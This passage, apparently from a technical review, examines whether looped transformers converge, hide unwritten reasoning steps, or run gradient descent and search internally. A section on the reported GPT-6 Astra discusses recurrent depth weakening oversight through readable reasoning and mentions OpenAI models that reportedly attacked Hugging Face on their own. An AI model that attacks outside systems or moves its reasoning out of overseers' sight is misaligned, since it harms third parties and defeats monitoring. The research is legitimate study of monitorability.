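Their controlled experiment is better evidence. They replaced $A$ with a single number in 140-million-parameter versions of Parcae, trained these with at most 16 loops, and then ran them for up to 128. When the number was 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse past 16 loops, while at 0.25 both stayed steady.

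The training method also affects convergence, so injection isn't the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues trained Huginn-style models with exactly five loops and then ran them for 64. Perplexity rose by more than 25% when the training signal had been backpropagated through all five loops, but by at most 2% when it had been backpropagated through only the last two.

### Is Ouro really drifting?

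Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six loops and found that whether tokens settle depends on the model's size. They counted a token as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter the size of its first ones. In Ouro 1.4B, the version that Blayney and colleagues tested, 10–19% of tokens settled, compared with 93–96% in Ouro 2.6B.

Shrinking steps don't prove that a state will converge, though. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink toward zero, but their sum grows without limit. Six loops are too few to tell whether the larger Ouro is converging or only slowing down.

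A related disagreement is whether the state should be the whole vector or only its direction. In many designs each sublayer rescales its input, so only the vector's direction affects what the sublayer computes. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) argues that a model trained with a fixed number of loops converges in this sense, because the vector's direction settles even as its length grows. Blayney and colleagues consider this kind of convergence an illusion, because a longer vector is harder to turn even if the layers add as much to it as before. Direction is still the better measure for predicting what the next layer will do.

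### Each loop repeats the stages of an ordinary model

Blayney and colleagues looked within each loop for stages like those Lad and colleagues proposed for ordinary language models. One of their measures was how widely each layer spreads its attention. This measure is 0 if every token attends to a single other token and 1 if attention is spread evenly over all earlier tokens.

The pattern of narrow and wide attention recurred in every loop. In Ouro, the pattern within one loop resembled the pattern across the full depth of a Llama model. Retrofitted models kept the stages of the models they came from, as expected, since they inherited the weights. Ouro and Parcae are more informative because they learned the stages from scratch. Huginn's pattern didn't match that of any ordinary model the researchers knew of, which they attribute to Huginn's repeated rescaling.

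Olszowiec and colleagues checked whether individual attention heads change function between loops. They described each head in the block's last layer by eight statistics about where it attends, then compared how much these statistics changed across loops with the typical difference between two heads. A score of 0 means that a head never changes, and 1 means that it has no stable identity. The models scored between 0.02 and 0.44, and about half of that change was a shift shared by all the heads.

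There is good evidence that looped language models repeat an update, if "update" means one pass through the whole block. The layers within the block still do different jobs. A loop that runs an entire language model four times, starting each pass from the previous result, therefore combines direct computation within each pass with refinement across passes.

Two other studies slightly complicate this account. According to Sesodia and colleagues, Francesco Pappone and colleagues found that looped models refine their internal state in small steps while that state also undergoes a larger drift, and Ferdinand Kapl and colleagues, in *From growing to looping* (2026), found that looped models resemble models that gain layers during training. Pappone and colleagues used a design with several separate looped blocks of one or two layers each, so their result may not apply to a single larger block.

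### Looking for a hidden chain of thought

Language models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. A looped model might instead take such steps internally, one or more per loop. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for these internal steps in Huginn.

Huginn, told to give only the answer, solved 19% of 2,000 small arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2. Its state was read after every layer across 16 loops, both with the ordinary logit lens and with the coda lens, which first passes the state through Huginn's own coda.

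The two lenses often decoded the same vector differently. After the block's fourth layer, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits. After the first layer, the coda lens gave words like "answer" and the logit lens gave digits. Across the whole run, the rank of the model's eventual answer rose and fell with a period of four layers.

That looks different from the smooth improvement nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2, but the cycle Blayney and colleagues found explains much of the difference. If each layer has its own fixed point, readings taken after every layer will keep oscillating even when nothing changes from one loop to the next. The coda was also trained to decode only the fourth layer's output. Comparing the same layer across loops removes the oscillation.

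Lu and colleagues' main test used 67 problems that Huginn got right and whose results were single digits. For 2 × 3 + 1, a chain of thought should make 6 rise in the ranking first and 7 later. Instead, the intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly in the first few loops, with the final answer generally ahead. In most examples the two changed places at around the sixth loop, which Lu and colleagues suggest could be a re-evaluation of the answer.

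The test has a weak control, because Lu and colleagues compared the two digits only with the word "the". Nearly all of the coda lens's top five readings after the fourth layer were numbers or minus signs, so a digit unrelated to the problem would probably have ranked above "the" too. The early rise of 6 may show only that the model is predicting a number.

Extra loops also did little for accuracy when Huginn had to answer directly:

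| Loops | GSM8K accuracy without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 4.5% |
| 16 | 4.8% |
| 32 | 4.9% |
| 64 | 4.7% |
| 256 | 4.6% |

With written reasoning and 64 loops, Huginn scored 24.9% under strict marking and 38.1% under lenient marking. Looping replaces very little of the written reasoning.

### Two explanations for the missing chain

Sesodia and colleagues found intermediate steps in their own looped models, and they offer two reasons why Lu and colleagues didn't. The first is that Lu and colleagues used lenses but trained no probes. In the cycle-walking models, the logit lens often missed nodes that probes could find.

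The second is training. A model that always runs eight loops can learn to spread a calculation over exactly eight, but Huginn can't do this because its number of loops changes at every training step. It does best to have a usable answer whenever the loop ends, which favours improving a complete answer over producing the result only at the last step.

Merin's experiments make the first explanation harder to test, because they show that probes can also miss information that is in the state. Merin tested whether a probe could read a digit copied from the question, which was certainly in the state. At the last token of the prompt, an ordinary probe read the digit correctly only 15–23% of the time in Ouro 1.4B, where chance is 10%. Merin then made ten copies of each question that differed only in that digit and subtracted their average state from each copy's state, which removes everything the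 copies share. A probe on the remainder read the digit correctly 92–97% of the time, so variation in the surrounding text had kept the ordinary probe from reading it.

A successful probe is also ambiguous. Every word that Merin varied left a trace at that position, even a colour in an irrelevant sentence, so a probe that seems to read $a + b$ may be reading $a$ and $b$ and adding them itself.

Merin used pairs of problems that differed only in the operation. In one, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more from a friend and uses 13, so the answer is 47 and the unwritten intermediate value is 60. In the other, the friend takes stickers instead of giving them. In Ouro 1.4B, just before the last digit of the answer, the state carried a trace that changed with the operation, as a computed intermediate value should.

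The trace of the intermediate value was faint, making up under 1% of the variation left after Merin removed the copied inputs and the answer. Ouro could also have computed the value backwards from the answer, since 47 + 13 is also 60. Replacing the trace with one from another problem changed the digit Ouro wrote in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement and 91% when Merin replaced the answer's own component. Merin concludes that it is unresolved whether Ouro uses the intermediate value.

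Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found a clearer example of an unwritten step. They gave the models the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", which requires identifying Italy without naming it. Italy was readable inside Ouro 2.6B from the second loop onwards, but the concept didn't pass directly from one loop to the next. At the end of each loop, Ouro turned its state into something close to a next-token prediction, and the next loop recomputed Italy.

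In Huginn, such content stayed readable across all 16 loops. Interventions on the injected text showed that the loop keeps recomputing this content from the text rather than simply storing it.

These findings suggest why a search for one step per loop finds almost no evidence of it. Each loop redoes much of the computation, so an intermediate fact can appear within one loop and again in the next, while the answer improves from loop to loop.

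Wang and Reid edited the state in two looped models, Ouro and Huginn, and the results fit this account. In Ouro, they had to repeat a change in every remaining loop because the next loop tended to restore the original content. In Huginn, a change had an effect only if they made it within about two loops of the measurement. Newton's rule also recovers when its answer is overwritten, so these results are stronger evidence of an error-correcting update than any smooth curve of predictions, but they are not evidence of competing candidates.

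### When the answer is ready, and when more loops spoil it

In most of these models, the top prediction for most output tokens is final after the first loop. Olszowiec and colleagues recorded the loop after which each token's top prediction stopped changing. In Ouro, Parcae and the retrofitted OLMo-2, 76–89% of the tokens in the models' answers reached that point in the first loop. In Huginn, only 33% did, and it took 8 to 11 loops to reach 90%.

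Huginn looks less exceptional if we count layers instead of loops. After one loop, its prediction has passed through only 8 layers, compared with 24 or 48 in Ouro. After eight to eleven loops, Huginn has used 36 to 48 layers, no more than Ouro 1.4B uses in two loops.

In Ouro, Parcae and retrofitted OLMo-2, 73–88% of the total change in the predicted probabilities came after the top token had settled, and that token's lead over the others kept growing. This resembles the three-layer network that favored A immediately and then only amplified it.

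Luo and Yu (2026) explain in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* how large score changes can leave an answer unchanged. If options A, B and C score 5, 3 and 1, and later 9, 6 and 1, A's score has changed by twice its original lead over B, yet its lead has grown. A test based only on the size of the changes couldn't rule out B overtaking A. On multiple-choice questions in Huginn and Ouro, accounting for the direction of each change showed that the answer was safe from being overtaken even earlier, by a further 22–34% of the total depth. Their method needs the completed run, so it can't be used to decide when a model should stop.

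An early decision also isn't necessarily a correct one. To measure accuracy, Olszowiec and colleagues had each loop predict the next token of the prompt, where the true token is known:

| Model | Change in accuracy with more loops |
|---|---|
| Huginn | Rises from 45% to 62%, then stays level |
| Parcae and retrofitted OLMo-2 | Gain 2–4 points in the first few loops, then stay level |
| Ouro 1.4B and 2.6B | Best at loop 3 or 4, then decline |
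| Ouro versions tuned for reasoning | Usually best at loop 1 or 2, then decline |

In the smaller reasoning version of Ouro, the loop changed 7.0% of first guesses from wrong to right and 9.1% from right to wrong. In the larger one, the figures were 3.9% and 6.3%. This shows that a loop can overwrite a correct prediction, which Tianyu Fu and colleagues had also reported in 2025. The decline doesn't show that the models' answers also get worse, because these versions learned to solve problems, not to predict the wording of prompts.

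Harder problems didn't make the loops behave very differently. The number of times the top prediction changed per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest levels of MATH. Only Huginn showed a clear effect, changing its top prediction more often as the numbers in arithmetic problems got longer.

*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) separates three causes of failure after too many loops. The model may never have computed the answer, may have computed it and lost it, or may still hold it in a form that later steps can't use. In looped transformers trained on a task with known steps, accuracy fell from 100% at the last loop used in training to 22.3% at loop 64, so those models had computed the answer and then lost it.

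### A fixed point is not an optimum

A process can converge even when there is no standard by which its result is best, although convergence in a network is sometimes taken as a sign that it has found the best answer by some standard. For example, if you enter any number in a calculator set to radians and keep pressing the cosine key, the result settles at about 0.739 because that number equals its own cosine.

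It is often possible to construct an objective for an update rule after the fact. For example, the rule $x \to 0.5x + 2$ is exactly a gradient descent step on the function $x^2/4 - 2x$, which has its minimum at 4. But applying the rule does not involve computing that function, so a network that applied the rule would not need to represent the function.

With more than one variable, the steps of an iterative rule may not be gradient descent on any function. For example, the rule $(x, y) \to (-y/2,\ x/2)$ rotates a point by 90 degrees and halves its distance from the origin. Starting from (8, 0), it gives (0, 4), (−2, 0), (0, −1) and so on towards (0, 0). Because these steps always include a sideways turn, no function exists for which they are gradient descent. An observer can still say that the rule minimizes the distance to (0, 0), but that description fits any process that closes in on an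 endpoint, once the endpoint is known.

A state may also stop changing because no computation remains. A loop that only copies its input is at a fixed point from the start, whatever the input. The trained cycle-walkers finished their walk and then stayed where they were. In both cases, we can infer from convergence that the computation is over, but not what kind of computation it was.

Convergence also doesn't guarantee a useful answer. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* attributes the problems with extra loops in its fixed-count models to the point where they converge. Each extra pass moves the state slightly towards that point, which the output head never saw in training.

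Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad built models that come closer to having an explicit objective. In their Attractor Models, an ordinary transformer proposes an output vector, and a solver then searches for a nearby fixed point of a second, smaller network. The solver tracks how much another pass would change the vector and stops when that amount is small enough. An experimenter would therefore know where to find the number that the solver is designed to reduce. But that number measures only how stable the answer is under another pass, not which outcomes the model favours. A Sudoku version with 27 million parameters solved 91.4% of very hard puzzles.

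After training, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad could remove the solver with little loss in performance, because the first network had learned to output a vector close to the fixed point. Huang and colleagues got a similar result by training a smaller network to predict the final state of Huginn-style loops directly. It processed prompts up to 1.79 times faster and scored 1.0 to 4.5 points lower on average. A single pass can therefore reach nearly the same state as a long refinement, so the final state is weak evidence of how a network computed it.

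### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

These questions became more pressing in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its Astra model. According to *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026), Astra uses this design in part of its architecture. The design can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, but it means that some reasoning steps are not written in natural language.

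AI companies read models' written reasoning to check for unauthorized actions. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that investigators had relied on this reasoning to reconstruct an incident in July, when several OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face. He called the use of recurrent depth "potentially reckless". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

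OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that monitoring could become harder, but for reasons that don't depend on changes like this one. He also promised more details of the architecture. Raschka, writing after Astra's release, also left open whether looping has anything to do with hidden reasoning.

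The evidence from open models gives the critics limited support. Huginn's loops replaced almost none of its written reasoning, and Merin found only a faint trace of an unwritten step in Ouro. But these models have at most 3.5 billion parameters, and small looped transformers do carry out many unwritten steps when training rewards it. Ordinary transformers also calculate without writing out the steps, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with 21, 42 and 49. How much reasoning a model can hide depends on how many dependent steps it can complete between written tokens, and looping makes those steps easier to add.

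Several of the experts Kahn interviewed had a similar concern. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and extending it until humans can no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

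## Transformers that run gradient descent on examples in the prompt

In-context learning is one case where researchers can write down an optimization algorithm that a transformer's layers may be running. The model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Pythia's layers make updates that lean slightly towards lower training loss, but they can't compute that loss. In in-context learning, the examples come with their answers, so the layers can compute an error and reduce it.

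*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) helped make linear regression the usual test. Each prompt gives example inputs, each a list of 20 numbers, with their outputs. An output is the sum of the input's numbers after each is multiplied by its own hidden weight. The prompt ends with a new input, and the network has to predict its output. The 20 weights are the same for every example in a prompt but new in each prompt, so memorizing old ones doesn't help.

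The textbook solution is least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples. It becomes exact at 20 examples. The trained transformer had an error of 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40.

### One attention layer, one gradient step

The algorithm is easiest to follow when each input is a single number $x_i$ with output $y_i$, and there is one weight $w$ to find. Half the total squared error is

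$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2$$

Gradient descent moves $w$ against the slope of $L$ at a learning rate $\eta$:

$$w \to w + \eta \sum_i (y_i - w x_i)\,x_i$$

Starting from $w = 0$, one step gives $w = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for a new input $x$ is then

$$w x = \sum_i (\eta\, y_i)(x_i\, x)$$

An attention layer computes sums of this form. It derives a key and a value from each example token and a query from the token it is updating, then adds up the values, each multiplied by the match between its key and the query. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) chose weights that make the key $x_i$, the query $x$ and the value proportional to $y_i$. They left out the softmax that ordinary attention applies to the matches, a simplification called linear attention. A linear attention layer with these weights performs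 exactly one gradient step.

A second step needs the errors that the first one left. In this construction, each layer also replaces the output stored at every example token with the part that $w$ doesn't yet explain, $y_i - w x_i$. The next layer does the same sum on these remainders. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the rate is 0.1 and the new input is 3:

| Layers run | Remainders at the two examples | Weight $w$ | Prediction for 3 |
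|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5, 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.5 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

The first layer adds 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1.0 to the weight, and the second adds 0.1 × (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) = 0.5. Each layer halves the distance between the weight and its correct value of 2. No token stores the weight, but an observer can work it out from the remainders.

This is iterative refinement in the strict sense, but a test that overwrites only the running prediction would miss it. If someone changes the prediction after the first layer from 3 to 10, the next two layers still add 1.5 and 0.75, because they compute their corrections from the remainders. The error of 7 stays to the end, as it does in the series machine for square roots. To see a recovery, the experimenter has to change the remainders and the prediction together so that they match a new weight. For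 a weight of 4, the remainders become −2 and −4 and the prediction becomes 12. From there, the next layers bring the weight to 3 and then 2.5.

### What trained networks learn

A construction shows only what a transformer could do, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks and compared it with a gradient descent step on 10,000 new tasks. The two made almost the same predictions, and those predictions changed in almost the same way when the new input changed slightly. On inputs larger than those in training, the trained layer and the gradient step got worse together.

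They then compared the weights and found that, after a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the constructed ones. A layer with weights halfway between the two had the same loss as either. This is stronger evidence than matching predictions, because a layer with those weights performs a gradient step however training found them. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single linear attention layer can do no better than one gradient step on such tasks, which helps explain why training arrives at these weights.

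Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Plain gradient descent is slow when the error rises much more steeply in some directions than in others. If one direction is 100 times as steep as another, a learning rate that removes the error in the steep direction in one step removes only 1% of the error in the shallow direction. The trained networks behaved like a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to even out the steepness.

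For a looped network with two passes, GD++ matched both the trained model's predictions and its weights. For five layers with separate weights, it matched the predictions, but networks with weights halfway between the trained and constructed ones did worse. The match was also looser with ordinary softmax attention and normalization. So the evidence about mechanism is strongest for the smallest networks and weakens as networks become more like real transformers.

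### Newton's method as a rival

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that deeper transformers improve too fast for gradient descent. Their candidate is Iterative Newton, which applies the idea behind the square-root rule to division. In the example with one weight, let $S = \sum_i x_i^2 = 5$. The method keeps an estimate $M$ of $1/S$ and improves it with

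$$M \to 2M - S M^2$$

The weight is $M$ times $\sum_i x_i y_i$, which is 10. Starting from $M = 0.1$:

| Newton updates | $M$ | Weight | Gradient steps to the same weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 1.875 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.1992 | 1.992 | 8 |

Each additional Newton update doubles the number of gradient steps needed to match the result. Methods like Newton's are called second-order because they use the curvature of the error as well as its slope.

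Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer on regression with 20 weights. They then froze the network and trained a new readout at each layer to get a prediction from it. For each layer, they found how many Newton updates, and how many gradient steps, produced the most similar errors. The matching number of Newton updates rose by about three per layer between layers 3 and 9, and the last few layers gave the least-squares answer. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, with some single layers adding hundreds.

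They also made half the directions 100 times as steep as the rest. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but the transformer still matched Newton's method after 21 updates, as it had on the easier data.

The same paper proves that a transformer can run $k$ Newton updates in $k + 8$ layers, using three layers for setup and five to read out the result. Twelve layers would allow only four updates, far fewer than the trained network seemed to complete, so it must be doing something other than this construction. Fu and colleagues claim only that it approximates some second-order method, and another such method, BFGS, fitted about as well. They also note that GD++, a gradient descent variant later studied by Max Vladymyrov and colleagues, converges at second-order speed. GD++ also corrects for curvature, so the two camps are closer than the names of their algorithms suggest.

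The simplest version of the task does not need either algorithm. With one weight, least squares is a single division, 10/5 = 2. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) shows that a small transformer can do this division with its normalization step. This was the main mechanism in some networks trained with a penalty that favours sparse weights, though another mechanism improved the fit. Training can therefore find a direct computation for a problem that other networks solve step by step.

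### Next-token training and the term "mesa-optimizer"

The networks in the 2022 study were trained only on regression prompts, which practically forces them to learn a regression method. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) studied networks that instead learned to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. The items were vectors, and in the simplest task each vector was the previous one rotated, with noise added. The rotation stayed the same within a sequence but changed between sequences, so the network had to infer it from the items so far.

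The proposed internal objective is the total squared error of a linear model $\Phi$ on the sequence up to time $t$:

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2$$

Here $s_{t'}$ is the item at time $t'$. Each pair of consecutive items is an example, with the first as the input and the second as its answer.

Probes found that the first layer of a trained seven-layer transformer joined neighbouring items, so that one token held both halves of an example. In later layers, probes could decode the next item more accurately with depth, along with a rescaled copy of the current input, which the proposed algorithm needs for its curvature correction. As the sequence went on, the prediction errors of three-layer and seven-layer transformers fell almost exactly as they did for three and seven steps of the algorithm. This agreement is more convincing because the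 researchers had tuned the algorithm's settings to perform well, not to imitate the transformers.

They also designed an attention layer that solves the whole least-squares problem at once. A network with one ordinary attention layer followed by one of these did better than the deeper standard transformers. The new layer reached the minimum of the same objective without refinement across depth.

von Oswald and colleagues call the learned procedure a mesa-optimizer to stress that it came from training and not from the design, and they present it as a toy model of what Hubinger and colleagues described. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training leads to such a procedure if the data meet a certain condition, and also finds limits to what the procedure can do.

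The label fits the 2019 definition only loosely. Like Newton's rule, a gradient layer improves a single candidate and never scores alternatives, so it refines an answer without doing internal optimization in the stricter sense. The layer also doesn't compute $L_t$, only the remainders that determine the slope of $L_t$.

### Does the match hold on unfamiliar data?

If a network runs a general algorithm, it should behave like that algorithm on data unlike its training data. Several studies found that transformers don't. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that their regression is near-perfect on familiar data but suddenly collapses after a moderate shift in the data, whereas least squares gets worse smoothly or stays exact.

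A collapse of that kind doesn't rule out gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. If the inputs in the example double to 2 and 4, with outputs 4 and 8, then at a rate of 0.1 a weight that starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 4 forever. With larger inputs, the weight diverges.

A mismatched learning rate can't explain a failure when only the outputs change, because the right rate for gradient descent depends only on the inputs. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) changed the outputs and kept the inputs' steepness the same. Gradient descent still worked but a 12-layer transformer didn't, which suggests that the transformer was not running a standard numerical method.

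In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) found that larger transformers with the same design and training recipe did equally well on ordinary problems but responded differently from one another to deliberately altered examples. Their responses also differed from those of one-step gradient descent and least squares. A match on ordinary data therefore doesn't show which algorithm a transformer is running.

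### Real language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that both the tasks and the constructed weights were artificial. Language models train on ordinary text, not on lists of examples from one narrow family of problems. At LLaMA-7B's size, the 2022 construction would set more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to zero, but the model's real matrices are far less sparse. The constructed weights also depend on the number of examples, which isn't fixed in advance for real prompts.

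Another objection is that language models are sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt, whereas gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order. Shen and colleagues also found that in-context learning and fine-tuning on the same examples changed language models' predictions differently. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

The 2023 study partly addresses the first objection, since its networks were trained only on next-token prediction and could then solve regression prompts, but its sequences were still far from human language. The sparsity argument is weaker than it looks because only certain products of the weight matrices have to match the construction. Rotating the network's internal coordinates would replace the zeros with nonzero values without changing the computation.

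The order argument rules out standard gradient descent but not every variant of it. In a language model, an example token can attend only to earlier tokens, so its remainder reflects only the examples before it. A stack of layers that each take a gradient step can therefore give different answers when the examples are reordered. The fine-tuning comparison also tests a different claim from the one in the regression studies, because fine-tuning changes the language model's own weights, while those studies propose that the model fits a small temporary model inside its activations.

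In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 pretrained language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts were sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random and emits a visible symbol at each step. As the sequences grew, the language models' predictions approached the best possible ones, but no single known algorithm matched the models' predictions across all 75 settings. Dai and colleagues ruled out Baum–Welch, which repeatedly re-estimates how the hidden process works.

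They then used activation patching on Qwen 3 1.7B to find out which candidate's internal quantities affect the output. A prediction based on a short window of recent symbols had the most consistent effect. In one setting, the probability of each hidden state was readable in the first three layers, but patching there didn't steer the output. These probabilities were also readable in OLMo 2 1B, but patching failed entirely.

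Dai and colleagues conclude that language models don't perform optimal iterative inference and instead learn "gradient-descent-like approximations". Their experiments support the first claim better than the second. The best-fitting family of short-window predictors includes some that learn by gradient steps and one that uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression can be solved directly with a formula, so the fit doesn't show that any layer takes a gradient step.

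### Elimination instead of descent

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) describes in-context learning as Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of hypotheses and shifts probability towards those that fit the evidence. In the paper's clearest task, a random code pairs each of 20 input symbols with a different output symbol. After 16 pairs, a new input has four equally likely outputs left, which is an uncertainty of 2 bits. A six-layer transformer matched the correct uncertainty to within 0.003 bits on average. The transformer can't have memorized the codes, because there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them.

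According to Agarwal and colleagues, the first layer sets out the hypotheses and later layers eliminate those that conflict with the evidence. Attention narrows with depth onto the symbols that are still possible, and removing any layer raises the error more than tenfold. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) found that attention also narrows in pretrained models, by 82% in Pythia-410M, 86% in Phi-2 and 31% in Llama-3.2-1B.

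The evidence for elimination doesn't show that the network is searching, although rejecting candidates sounds closer to search than gradient descent does. The measured uncertainty falls from one position in the prompt to the next, as more pairs appear, which doesn't reveal what happens from layer to layer. The right answer requires only a list of the outputs already used, which a single attention layer could collect before later layers spread the probability over the rest. Attention would also narrow in a network that was simply looking something up. A better test would be to restore an eliminated symbol partway through the layers and see whether later layers remove it again.

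The Bayesian account describes the answer and the gradient account describes a way to reach it, so both can be true. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, if the hidden weights and the noise follow bell curves, the average weight under Bayesian inference is exactly the ridge regression solution, which gradient descent can approximate. In the running example, with a variance of 1 for both the weight and the noise, that average is 10/(5 + 1), or about 1.67. Two gradient steps at a rate just under 0.12 give the same number. In Agarwal and colleagues' regression task, a four-layer transformer came close to the exact Bayesian prediction, a result compatible with either method and with a direct formula.

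### What matching every layer would prove

Even a perfect match at every layer, on every possible prompt, wouldn't prove that a network runs gradient descent. Suppose a network's first layer computes and stores $w_1 = \eta\sum_i x_i y_i$ and $S = \sum_i x_i^2$. The second layer adds $w_1(1 - \eta S)$ to the weight, the third adds $w_1(1 - \eta S)^2$, and so on. With the same examples, this network produces 1.0, 1.5 and 1.75. It matches gradient descent on any other examples too, but each layer computes its own term of a series without responding to an error.

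Changing an internal value separates the two networks. Suppose an experimenter raises the second example's remainder after the first layer from 2 to 3. The next gradient layer then adds 0.1 × (1 × 1 + 3 × 2) = 0.7 to the weight instead of 0.5. The series network has no remainder to change. Much of the evidence about deeper networks consists of matched predictions and rates of improvement, which can't distinguish these two networks. The single-layer result of 2022 is safer because it rests on the weights.

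### An objective that ends with the prompt

If the strongest version of the claim is true and some language models do run gradient descent on their prompts, their internal objective would be to fit the examples in the prompt. Training fixes the form of this objective, and the prompt supplies the numbers that go into it. Daneshmand shows that other objectives are possible in principle, using a hand-built transformer that pairs up two sets of points so that the total squared distance between partners is small. Sorting a list is a special case of this problem. Both objectives concern only the contents of the prompt, whereas the agent that navigates to red objects has an objective about its surroundings.

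Even an inner objective this narrow can be the wrong one. When von Oswald and colleagues gave their sequence-trained networks a regression prompt, the first layer joined every pair of neighbouring tokens, as it had learned to do. This correctly joined each input to its output, but also joined each output to the next, unrelated input. A prompt with $n$ examples therefore produced $n - 1$ false ones, which the later layers also fitted. This reduced accuracy, and at first the error rose with more examples. Adding a specially trained separator token between examples reduced the problem considerably.

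This is a small version of the failure that Hubinger and colleagues warned about, and it is harmless here because it can only produce a bad estimate.

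## Networks that search or look ahead

A gradient step on the examples in a prompt improves a single answer without comparing it to alternatives. Comparing alternatives is more useful in route-finding, chess and puzzles, because the obvious next step is often a mistake. Researchers have looked inside networks trained on each of these tasks.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguish planning from search. A plan is a sequence of future actions. Search generates several full or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and picks the one with the highest value. A network can hold a plan without having searched for it, just as a commuter can follow a familiar route without comparing alternatives. Evidence of search must therefore show that the network generates candidates, assigns each a value and chooses between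 them based on those values.

### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer to find routes through trees. Each prompt lists the 15 edges of a 16-node tree, followed by a goal and the root, and the network outputs the path from the root to the goal. This is difficult because a node can have two children, only one of which leads to the goal. The network found the correct path in 99.7% of unseen trees.

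The network avoids this difficulty by working backwards from the goal. Its first layer joins the two ends of each edge, so the token for the lower node also carries the upper node. Each later layer finds the edge that ends at the current node and copies that edge's upper node. If the edges above goal G are A→B, B→C and C→G, layer 2 produces C, layer 3 produces B and layer 4 produces A. Five such layers can climb five edges.

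Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by replacing one layer's attention output with the output from a different tree that had the same node at the corresponding height. If the layer passes on only that node, the swap should not hurt performance. For paths of up to five edges, performance barely dropped. The looped cycle-walkers mostly failed a similar test.

The network is an untied transformer, yet it learned the same operation in five layers. That counts against the expectation that an ordinary transformer won't learn one routine several times, though this one has only 1.2 million parameters and a single task. The result also shows how a test that skips layers could mislead. If the five layers are interchangeable, deleting one would shorten the climb by one edge, and a benchmark of mostly short routes would make that layer look unnecessary.

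On longer paths, the network also climbs from several other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths at tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them later. Replacing the stored paths had no effect for paths of up to four edges, but had a significant effect for paths of more than five.

Backward chaining has no candidates to compare, because it moves from each node to its parent, and a node in a tree has only one parent. A fallback rule in the last two layers comes closer to a comparison. It raises the logits of the current node's children and lowers those of leaves, so a child with children of its own scores higher than a leaf. But this rule doesn't take the goal's location into account, and Brinkmann and colleagues reasonably call it a heuristic.

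### Why reachable distance can double

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used graphs whose nodes can have several incoming and several outgoing edges. Given a start and a goal, the network must output the next node on a route between them. They propose that each node's token stores the set of nodes reachable from that node, and that each layer merges these sets.

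Suppose the start node has edges to both A and P. One path continues A→B→C→D→G, and the other continues P→Q→R→T→U. The goal is G.

| Stage | Reachable from A | Reachable from P |
|---|---|---|
| After reading the edges | B | Q |
| After one merge | B, C | Q, R |
| After two merges | B, C, D, G | Q, R, T, U |

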